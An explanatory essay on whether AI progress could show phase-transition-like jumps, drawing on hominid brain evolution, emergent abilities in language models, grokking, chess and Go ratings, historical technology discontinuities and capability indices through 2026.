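Culture may even have caused some of the growth in brain size. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* contrasts two explanations for the rapid threefold increase. In the first, individuals needed more intelligence to outwit rivals who were also becoming cleverer. In the second, larger brains let people learn more from their group, and the growing store of knowledge made still larger brains worthwhile. Both describe a runaway process, but in the second, much of the benefit of a larger brain depends on having knowledgeable neighbours.

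Yudkowsky takes this seriously, and points out that we can't give full credit for nuclear weapons to our large population, then to writing, and then again to our brains. If most of the credit belongs to language and large populations, less remains for individual intelligence, and an AI with a better brain than ours might gain far less over us than we gained over chimpanzees. But he also expects that chimpanzees able to transfer skills directly between brains would still not understand linear algebra after a million years. Culture depends on minds that can absorb it, so intelligence and communication probably worked together.

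The term "phase transition" covers three claims: a change of growth regime, a jump in level and a difference in kind. The hominid case best supports the first. It gives little support to a jump in level, since the gap between us and chimpanzees looks abrupt mainly because the hominids in between are extinct. A difference in kind is possible, but Yudkowsky's argument about chimpanzees given a million years rests on intuition, because nobody can run the experiment.

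### A search for the wrong thing

Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, not for abilities such as landing on the Moon. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* therefore objects that the pace of evolution provides little evidence about a search for intelligence itself. Early humans may not even have been disproportionately better than earlier hominids at surviving and reproducing, since there were still only a few million humans after nearly 300,000 years.

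If skills such as mathematics were side effects, a process that selected for them might have produced them earlier, in animals with chimpanzee-sized brains and abilities like ours but somewhat weaker. AI developers test for useful skills at every stage, so they might see gradual progress where evolution left a wide gap.

Yudkowsky's report compares engineering with evolution, though it doesn't answer this objection directly. He expects every stage to be easier for engineers, who can foresee problems and revise a whole design, whereas under natural selection, each intermediate form must be useful. Freely rotating wheels, for example, are efficient but have hardly ever evolved, because few of the steps towards one are useful. He also notes that evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from there to us. He would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build a mind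 like that of *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to match ours. That would require the last stage to be unusually hard for engineers in particular, which he sees no reason to expect.

This reply works only if AI gains abilities in roughly the order that evolution produced them. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that if the last stretch turned out to be slow, he would conclude that engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like its mind. AI has developed in a very different order. Language models could write passable essays while robots were still far clumsier than apes. The time evolution took to get from one ability to another is therefore a poor guide to how long engineers will take.

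### Whether another threshold lies ahead

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, once found the hominid argument fairly compelling. In a conversation with Yudkowsky, part of a series published in late 2021, he explained why he had changed his mind. He said that the rapid human advance came partly from a sharp cultural shift, which won't recur when people train AI. From the beginning, an AI can learn from the culture that humans had to build from nothing.

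Yudkowsky replied that AI would have advantages humans lack. People can't join their brains together, but developers might run more and more of an AI, which he called "communication between humans, but squared". Ngo answered that, at the time, it was quite hard to improve a trained neural network's results by giving it more computation as it worked. That has changed since 2024, as developers have released models that reason at length and do better on hard problems when given more time.

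They also disagreed more generally about what to learn from a single threshold. Yudkowsky argued that complicated systems often contain thresholds, and that AI's history looks smooth in advance only because nobody knows its details. He thought human history should lead us to expect other strange thresholds. Ngo replied that people will fill in for whatever AI can't yet do. He argued that culture was a sharp threshold for our ancestors because they had nobody to learn it from, and that they would have developed more gradually if another intelligent species had taught them.

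Yudkowsky partly agreed, and said this was why he expected AI to have little effect on economic output until it could bypass human workers altogether. Both could be right about different periods. While people still do part of the work, they smooth out AI's uneven abilities but also limit it to their pace. If AI learned to do the rest, output could accelerate suddenly even though its abilities had improved gradually.

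In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the argument on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on that site, compares intelligence to nuclear fission. Adding uranium smoothly raises the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if that number is just below one and runs away if it is just above. Our ancestors' brains likewise improved a little at a time until a huge gap opened between humans and other apes. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody knows where the thresholds for AI lie, and that a model three or four times larger might or might not be enough to cross one.

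They also concede much of Ngo's point, writing that language and science may not be thresholds for AI because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start. They suggest other possible thresholds, such as better long-term memory or the point at which AI can build smarter AI.

Their own figures show that the size comparison predicts little. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. In four years, language models grew by the ratio between a chimpanzee's brain and ours five or six times in succession. They became far more useful, but no single step opened a gap like the one between apes and people. AI Impacts had already given a reason to expect this. If extra hardware brings outsized gains, developers will use a lot of it early on, leaving little of the gain to arrive suddenly near the human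 level.

The hominid case therefore neither implies nor rules out a second threshold above the human level. Yudkowsky finds it implausible that a species as young as ours has already passed all the important thresholds. He suggests that we may be only 1% of the way across the threshold of communication, since we can't copy our skills directly into one another. He acknowledges that the first 1% might bring most of the benefit, which would weaken his argument.

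Copying is the most concrete candidate. When a surgeon dies, most of her skill is lost, but a developer can duplicate a trained AI with everything it has learned. In the simple model of culture above, this would raise *q* almost to 1 for skills that people can't write down. How much that would speed up progress depends on how much the loss of such skills holds us back today, which we can't learn from the fossil record. An AI wouldn't have to be more intelligent than a person to have this advantage, because it comes from being software.

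## Sudden abilities in neural networks as they grow

Researchers can train one neural network design at many sizes and test every version. This should make a jump in ability much easier to find than it is in evolution, where nobody can test the missing hominids between chimpanzees and people.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts on average, and a loss of 2.2 means that it typically gives the token that actually comes next a probability of about one in nine. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as developers use larger models, more text or more computation. For a model with N parameters trained on a fixed amount of text, the law is:

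L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

L∞ is the error that no model can remove, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. If α is 0.1, a model ten times larger has 21% less removable error, and halving that error takes a model about a thousand times larger. Curves of this kind have held over more than seven orders of magnitude without a visible step. They show diminishing returns in prediction error, but a small fall in that error might still bring a large gain in a particular ability.

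### Abilities that smaller models lack

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of apparent cases of abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. Performance stays near chance up to some model size and then climbs well above it, a pattern they described as a phase transition.

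One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose clearly above zero at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got 80.4% of three-digit additions right in a similar test, according to *a survey on GPT-3* (2022).

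The same models improved steadily with size on other tasks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports scores on trivia questions of 7%, 16%, 27%, 32%, 42%, 52%, 58% and 71% for the eight models, from smallest to largest.

Wei and colleagues also listed the size at which each ability first appeared. Some of their entries are below.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (calculations) |
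|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, with written working | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10^19 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10^22 |
| Benefiting from step-by-step reasoning on maths problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10^23 |
| Judging whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 3 × 10^24 |

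The last entry shows why it can be a mistake to give up on an ability too early. GPT-3 did no better than chance on this task when given a single example, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. PaLM, another Google model, later succeeded because it was larger, without the redesign they had proposed.

Size alone is a poor control parameter, because the sizes at which abilities appear are much less fixed than the boiling point of water. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) barely did. They suggest better training data may have been one reason. Teaching models to follow instructions at first seemed to help only those with at least 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got it to help a model with 11 billion.

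### Smooth progress and strict scoring

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) gives the simplest form of the argument, in which a model's underlying ability is x but its score is xⁿ, so steady growth in x can look like a sudden leap.

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and is marked correct only if every step is right. If the steps succeed independently, the chance of getting the problem right is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

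| Accuracy per step | Average steps right, out of ten | Answers wholly right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Progress looks gradual if each correct step earns credit, but if only whole answers count, scores stay near zero until accuracy per step reaches about 0.8. A short test exaggerates the effect. At an accuracy of 0.50 per step, a model solves about one ten-step problem in a thousand, so it would most likely score zero on a test of 200.

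*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer and his co-authors found mostly smooth curves when they redrew published results with continuous measures, though they accepted that some real discontinuities might exist. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that their argument is about predictability and doesn't rule out strict scoring. Strict scores are often the ones that matter in practice. If one wrong line makes a program useless, for example, a smooth rise in accuracy per line can produce a sudden rise in usefulness.

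The simple formula can't fully explain even the arithmetic results. The largest GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80% of three-digit ones, 26% of four-digit ones and 9% of five-digit ones. If it had been equally accurate on every digit, its 80% score on three-digit sums would imply an accuracy of about 93% per digit, which would give about 75% on four-digit sums and 70% on five-digit ones. The actual scores were far lower, so the model must also have been less accurate per digit on longer sums.

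Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six of their tasks, the probability that models gave to the correct answer improved at sizes where the official score was still flat. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer to be entirely correct. That reply is weaker than it looks, because multiple-choice questions are also scored all or nothing. A model can give the right option a higher probability without its score changing until that option overtakes the others.

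### A threshold in the training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on different amounts of the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then compared each model's scores on twelve tests with its loss instead of its size.

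Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of school maths problems and its Chinese translation. Multiple-choice format alone can't explain the delay, because scores on one of the reading tests, which has nearly the same format as MMLU, rose from the start. Du and colleagues think those four tests are harder.

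For the two exams, they repeated the comparison with smooth measures. The probability that a model gave to the correct option also stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. They then used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the true values (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. A model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The models' Brier scores improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, which means that their probabilities were becoming more even across the options without becoming more accurate about which one was correct.

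This is good evidence that scoring doesn't create every threshold. But Du and colleagues did not repeat the check on the maths problems, where answers are still marked right or wrong, so Schaeffer's explanation might hold there. The value of 2.2 also applies only to their text and how they split it into tokens.

The curve has a corner at the threshold they found, but no jump. Scores rise gradually from chance level, like the magnetisation of cooling iron. Together, the threshold and the scaling law explain why abilities seem to depend on model size. If an ability begins at a loss of η, a model trained on a fixed amount of text needs at least N₀·(η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters to show it. Other changes, such as longer training, can also lower the loss, so a smaller model can cross the same threshold.

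### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

Research since 2025 has supported a position between Wei's and Schaeffer's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on the internal mechanisms of AI systems, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps. Researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples and in networks' internal representations during a single training run. They often still don't know whether a change in behaviour reflects a real change of mechanism. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* follows Schaeffer's call for continuous internal measures and reports that several change abruptly at the same time.

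The idea of a critical size has less support. Every network starts training from random settings, and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that these settings can affect whether a network of a given size acquires an ability. When an ability appears during training is also partly random. A chart with one network per size may therefore show a clear threshold that would have moved if the developers had retrained the networks from new random settings.

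The paper also reports an experiment in which altering a few attention heads, the parts of a network that select which earlier words to draw on, could bring out an ability before the network would have acquired it in training. The network must already have had all but a small component of what the ability needed.

The quantisation model, described in the same paper, is one explanation of how a network's overall loss can fall smoothly even if the network learns skills suddenly. It treats a language model's knowledge as a large number of separate skills, each learned all at once. Suppose predicting text requires the k-th most common skill with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α). A model that has learned the n most common skills still makes errors whenever it needs one of the others, and the frequencies of those missing skills add up to a total roughly proportional to 1/(α·n^α). The loss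 therefore follows a power law, and the curve is smooth because the model learns different skills at different times.

### Learning the rule after memorising the examples

Grokking is a sudden jump in ability during the training of a single small network. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave a network equations from arithmetic modulo 97, which uses only the numbers from 0 to 96 and wraps around like a clock. They trained it on half of the 9,312 entries in the division table and tested it on the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. With about 400,000 parameters, the network had ample room to memorise the training examples.

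The network memorised the training examples in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the unseen half, it showed little sign of having learned anything until about 100,000 steps, but by about a million it was almost perfect, because it was now working out answers instead of recalling them.

The published chart has a logarithmic time axis, which makes the change look sudden. The rise probably took hundreds of times more steps than the memorising. The long delay is still surprising, because the network had already learned all its training examples and nothing seemed likely to cause further improvement.

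Whether a network groks depends on how it is trained. Power and colleagues found that on another task, when the network saw between 25% and 30% of the table, each percentage point removed raised the typical time to learn the rule by 40% to 50%. Learning therefore took about six times as long at 25% as at 30%. When the network saw much more of the table, the delay mostly disappeared. It never learned one of the more complicated operations, even from 95% of the table. Weight decay, which keeps pulling the network's parameters towards zero, more than halved the data needed compared with most other methods.

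*Omnigrok* (2022) produced grokking with images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker than in such puzzles and needed an unusual training set-up. Large language models rarely reach the stage at which grokking begins, because their training usually ends well before they have memorised most of their text.

Researchers still disagree about what kind of transition grokking is. One widely discussed theory describes it as a change from "lazy" learning, in which a network fits its examples but hardly changes its internal representations, to "rich" learning, in which it builds new ones. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that changes in the overall size of a network's parameters often accompany grokking, but that nobody has established whether they cause it. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tested 384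 combinations of training settings and fitted a power law to the time at which generalisation begins.

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) applies the standards of physics more strictly. Since networks are finite, the test is whether the change gets steeper in larger ones, and a single sharp curve proves little. The paper also discusses a rival explanation, in which grokking resembles the slow formation of glass. A cooling liquid turns to glass when it becomes too sluggish to rearrange itself, without a phase transition like freezing. A network that slowly drifts towards a better solution could likewise improve late and noticeably without a critical point.

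### A transition derived from equations

For a simple enough network, it is possible to calculate whether a transition exists. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, did this for attention, the operation by which language models combine information from different words. An attention layer can choose words by their position, for instance by always using the previous word, or by their meaning. Cui and colleagues trained one such layer to imitate a target that did both:

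target attention = (1 − ω) × semantic part + ω × positional part

The number ω sets how much the target depends on position. The layer learns from n example sentences in which each word is a list of d numbers. The control parameter is n/d, the amount of data relative to the length of those lists. Of the two order parameters, m measures how closely the layer's weights match the codes for position, and θ measures how closely they match the target's hidden weights for meaning.

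The equations have two relevant solutions, which can be pictured as valleys in a landscape where height is the training loss. In the positional valley, m is above zero and θ is zero. In the semantic valley, m is zero and θ is above zero. With little data, the positional valley is deeper. As n/d rises, the difference in depth shrinks until, at a critical value, the semantic valley becomes deeper and the best solution switches abruptly from position to meaning. Boiling water is similar, because two distinct states exist on both sides of the transition and only their ranking changes. The critical value generally rises with ω, because the semantic part of the target is then fainter and takes more data to detect.

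Before the switch, the attention layer made larger errors than a simpler model that could use only position, but with enough data beyond the critical value it made smaller ones. The theory is exact only when n and d are infinite, but simulations with d = 1,000 agreed well with it.

Even so, the model is much simpler than a real language model, with one layer and one attention head instead of many of both. The sentences in the worked example are two words long, and the words are random numbers chosen independently, without grammar. The derivation also assumes that an algorithm converges, which Cui and colleagues believe but have not proved.

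A bigger limitation is that the theory identifies the best solution without showing that training would find it. In their main simulations, the researchers reached the semantic valley by starting the layer at the target's own hidden weights, which no real developer would know. From a random start, the layer could end in either valley or get stuck somewhere else.

The derivation is strong evidence, though not a proof, that a learning system can have a sharp transition in the physicist's sense. But the transition's control parameter is the amount of data relative to d, and increasing d alone would move the layer away from the semantic solution. The derivation therefore gives no reason to expect that making a network larger will, by itself, suddenly improve its abilities.

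### General ability and the human level

None of these results shows a jump in general ability. The abilities that Wei and colleagues listed appeared at model sizes from 40 million to 540 billion parameters, a ratio of more than 13,000. If language models became generally intelligent at one critical size, their abilities should have appeared much closer together. The appendix to Wei and colleagues' paper lists 137 emergent abilities, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), but the quantisation model predicts many separate jumps even in a system that improves smoothly overall.

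The shared threshold that Du and colleagues found is the best candidate for a broader jump in ability, since scores on four tests in two languages began to improve at about the same loss. But two of the four tests use the same maths problems in different languages, the other two are similar exams, and the models had been improving on eight other tests long before they reached that loss. Step-by-step reasoning is another candidate, because it helps with many kinds of problem. In Wei's examples it began to help only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters, but that size, like the others on the list, may depend on how developers train the model.

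*Emergence* (2025) discusses a distinction that David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell draw between emergent capabilities and emergent intelligence. They associate intelligence with solving problems faster and with fewer resources. A model that learns to add three-digit numbers after a tenfold increase in training has gained a capability, but that alone doesn't show that it has become more efficient at learning.

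A jump in general ability would require many skills to appear at once. If those skills were common in ordinary text, the jump would produce a step in the loss curve, and researchers have not seen one in the range they have measured. The loss is less informative about rarer skills, because a model might become much better at scientific reasoning while its predictions improved on only a tiny share of words, which would hardly change the average.

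The known thresholds also lie far below the human level. On MMLU, the change comes when models first score above the 25% expected from guessing. Many schoolchildren can add three-digit numbers, and a patient person could complete the division table modulo 97. Most of the models in these studies were much weaker than skilled people at the tasks they improved on, so the studies could not have detected a transition at or above the human level.

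## Passing the human level in chess, Go and general benchmarks

Board games provide a record of progress through the human level, which the studies of small language models could not. Programs began at or below the level of human beginners, ended far above every champion, and had ratings along the way. If the human level were a critical point, their strength should have jumped there or their rate of improvement should have changed.

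### Chess

Human Elo ratings in chess run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, the record Magnus Carlsen set in 2014. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has listed ratings for programs since 1984. The table combines figures from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*.

| Year | Leading program | Elo rating | Points gained per year since the previous row |
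|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | about 800 | – |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | 31 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | 58 |
| 2020 | The association's top program | 3558 | 47 |

Rybka reached a rating of 2902 when the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. Chess programs had taken about 49 years to get from beginner to superhuman play. They gained 58 points a year in the two decades before they overtook people and 47 a year in the fourteen years afterwards, so no one could work out where the human level was from the programs' ratings alone.

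AI Impacts took the 1957 figure from a graph by Moravec that gives no source, so the figure is uncertain. Programs' ratings also come mostly from games against other programs, so the comparison with people is approximate. An error in that comparison would change the estimated date when programs passed people, but it couldn't hide a sudden jump in the programs' own ratings.

That curve has one noticeable step, in 2007 or 2008, which AI Impacts estimated was equal to a bit over five years of ordinary progress. The step came soon after chess programs passed the human level, but the likely cause is that the Swedish testers had moved from an old single-core computer to a much faster one with four cores.

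The match of 1997, in which IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, seemed far more sudden. Deep Blue was a purpose-built supercomputer, which helps to explain why it won nine years before programs on ordinary machines caught up, and one match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player overall. But even steady progress looks sudden in match results. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's (d is negative if it is below), the Elo formula is:

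expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Suppose a program gains 50 rating points a year, roughly the pace of real chess programs, and always plays the same champion.

| Year | Program's rating relative to the champion | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 9% |
| 4 | −200 | 24% |
| 8 | 0 | 50% |
| 12 | +200 | 76% |
| 16 | +400 | 91% |

The program improves by the same amount every year, yet it goes from hopeless to dominant in sixteen years, with nearly two thirds of the change in the middle eight. The same shift happens against an opponent of any strength. The ratings above imply that programs made this shift against a club player rated 1500 between about 1967 and 1989, and hardly anyone considered it a turning point in the history of intelligence.

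People kept playing chess after programs surpassed the best human players. Carlsen called DeepMind's AlphaZero his hero, and AI Impacts thinks the human record is probably higher than it would have been without programs to learn from. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalic and Vaci, 2024), which analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players, also suggests that AI has improved human play rather than replaced it.

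### Go

Go is a better candidate for a leap. No program had beaten a professional in an even game until October 2015, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) contrasts this six-month rise with the slow progress of earlier Go programs.

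Go ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1 kyu, then up through the amateur dan grades. Professionals have separate dan grades. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* puts all these ranks on one scale, measured in handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player gets at the start. One amateur grade is worth one stone, and one professional grade is worth a third of a stone. Late in 1997, three Taiwanese trainee professionals each gave Handtalk, then the leading program, a handicap of 11 stones. Handtalk won two of the three games, which put it at about 6 kyu.

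On this scale, Fan, a 2-dan professional, was 11⅔ stones above Handtalk, and Lee, a 9-dan, was another 2⅓ above Fan. Programs took eighteen years to close the first gap and five months to close the second. At the earlier rate, the second gap would have taken about three and a half years, so AlphaGo beat Lee roughly three years earlier than that rate implied. AlphaGo had beaten Fan 5–0, so it may already have been well above his level, in which case more of the improvement came before October 2015. AlphaGo also used far more hardware than its predecessors. It played Fan on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, while programs at an event eleven months earlier had run on two-core laptops.

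Progress in computer Go had already changed pace more than once, after changes of method, while programs were still much weaker than the champions. From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors hardly helped Go programs. Programmers then adopted a search method that could use the extra power, and late in 2014 they began to add deep neural networks.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates superhuman play to 2017, more than thirty years after programs passed beginners. In May of that year AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. By October DeepMind had a new version that won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Under the Elo formula, that result implies a gain of 363 points just above the human level, or about seven years' progress at the pace of computer chess. But the method had changed again, because the new version learned entirely by playing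 itself. Games between related programs may also exaggerate how much better the newer one would do against other opponents.

Human players learned from the machines here too. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* discusses research by Shin and colleagues (2023), who concluded that superhuman AI can improve people's decisions by leading them to try new moves.

### The width of the human range

AI Impacts compiled similar histories for other tasks. The human range is the span from weak human performance to the best human performance.

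| Task | Programs match beginners | Programs match the best people | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| English draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 |
| ImageNet, labelling photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Some of the dates given for AI surpassing the best humans are generous. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, the program Chinook won the 1994 title after six draws because the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew with cancer. In StarCraft, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional but not the world's best. Korzekwa (2020) notes in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* that the comparison also depends on whether the program is allowed to give commands faster than a person can.

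ImageNet is the exception, and its human range is poorly measured. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) takes its beginner level from five people, who labelled between 74% and 89% of the pictures correctly. Its expert level, an error rate of 5.1%, comes from the better of two trained annotators. People don't compete at labelling photographs, so nobody knows how good a lifelong specialist would be. AlexNet, the neural network that passed the beginner level in 2012, was well ahead of its rivals, but AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts its lead at less than ten years of earlier progress.

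Progress in medical diagnosis looks more like progress in the games. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that programs took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it in diagnosing this eye disease, but the dates it gives, 1996 and 2016, are twenty years apart.

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, drew on such cases to argue that if AI takes decades to cross the human range in each of many separate skills, a general AI system that combines them should also need some time to get from the level of an unskilled worker to that of an AI researcher.

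A reader objected that the human range in chess reflects training as much as intelligence. A grandmaster differs from a beginner mainly in having studied chess for years, but the relevant comparison for AI is between people with equal training. Chess ratings allow a rough check. Programs took 49 years to get from a rating of 800 to Kasparov's, but only around eleven to get there from 2200, which is about professional level. In Go, they went from beating a professional to beating the top-ranked player in nineteen months. The objection is sound, and it considerably shortens the expected time to cross the human range, though even nineteen months leaves room for intermediate versions.

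Grace herself raised another doubt. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware, but she estimated very roughly, from the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence, that doubling a human brain would add 300. An AI that gained 300 points from each doubling of hardware could cross the human range several times faster than chess programs did. But doubling a human brain would increase its size by about seven standard deviations, far beyond the sizes for which anyone has measured the correlation.

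*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30% to 50% of the recent gains in chess to computing power and the rest to better algorithms. A long rise through the range of human skill can therefore include many separate inventions, none of them enough to take programs through the whole range.

### Leaps in other technologies

Games are a small sample, so AI Impacts also looked at technology in general. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) collected 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 is a hundred years' progress in five years, so it arrived 95 years early.

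Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and fifteen had one equal to at least a hundred. Many of these trends were too irregular for a jump to mean much. Ten events, affecting twelve trends (32%), caused jumps of more than a century that the researchers also judged to be clear breaks with the past. They treat 32% as an upper limit on how common such jumps are, because they had picked trends that seemed likely to contain them.

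The ten events in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) include an Egyptian pyramid, the steamship Great Eastern, two telegraph cables and the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They used a newly discovered source of energy and needed a critical mass of material, so they come as close as any technology to a literal phase transition.

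The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but their speed made no difference to Atlantic crossings until their range reached about 1,600 miles. By then they were roughly four times as fast as the best liners. AI could make a similar jump in a job where it is useless until it has every necessary skill, because by then it may be far better than people at some of them. AI Impacts replies, much as Ngo did to Yudkowsky, that people can usually supply the skills AI lacks.

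The size of a jump depends on the curve chosen for the earlier trend. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fitted the growth of naval ships better.

Neither of the two AI trends in the collection, chess and image recognition, had a jump equal to ten years of progress. But a smaller jump could still matter in AI, where two years can transform the leading systems. A more useful finding for AI may be that 15 of the 38 trends had sharp changes in their growth rate, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

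### General models since 2023

Language models do many kinds of work, so the research organisation Epoch AI combines their results on nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses at least four scores for each model. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. It later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, which implies a rise of about 16 points a year since GPT-5.

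In these figures, growth sped up without a sudden jump in level. By September 2026 the frontier was about 17 points above where the old rate would have taken it, which is most of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models is two to three times as steep and starts higher, so there was a one-off jump as well as faster progress.

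OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models, scored 136.6 on the index in September 2024, against 130 for the best model of that June. Ordinary models were improving by about 6 points a year, so o1-mini was ten or eleven months ahead of them. Given the uncertainty in its score, the gain could have been anything from 3 to 8 points.

Two ordinary models filled the gap within six weeks of o1-mini's release, scoring 132.7 and 134.3, and GPT-4.5 overtook o1-mini the following February. Systems of intermediate ability could evidently exist, so the change was unlike boiling. The combination of a small jump and a lasting change of slope does fit the pattern Grace noticed in other technologies.

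The acceleration may not be general. The three measures that sped up cover mostly programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by trial and error on a huge scale. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, which gives models five attempts at a programming task without outside tools, but that measure had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well, so the data can't establish how fast progress will become.

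The bend also doesn't mark the human level. The index has no ratings for people, and the models of 2024 were already better than most people at some tasks and worse than children at others. New training methods explain the bend better than machines improving themselves, because people still did nearly all AI research at the time.

### Benchmarks that fill up within months

Scores on single benchmarks have risen much more abruptly than the index. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player must work out, and people can solve all of them. The best model available when the benchmark was released in March 2026 scored 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. These last two results look like a sudden jump to near-human ability.

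Much of the abruptness comes from the shape of the scale. Epoch's mathematics measure, for example, uses this formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

chance = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. This is the Elo formula with the question as the opponent. If a is 0.5 per point of ability, the chance of a correct answer rises from 10% to 90% over about 9 points, which a model gaining 15 points a year covers in seven months.

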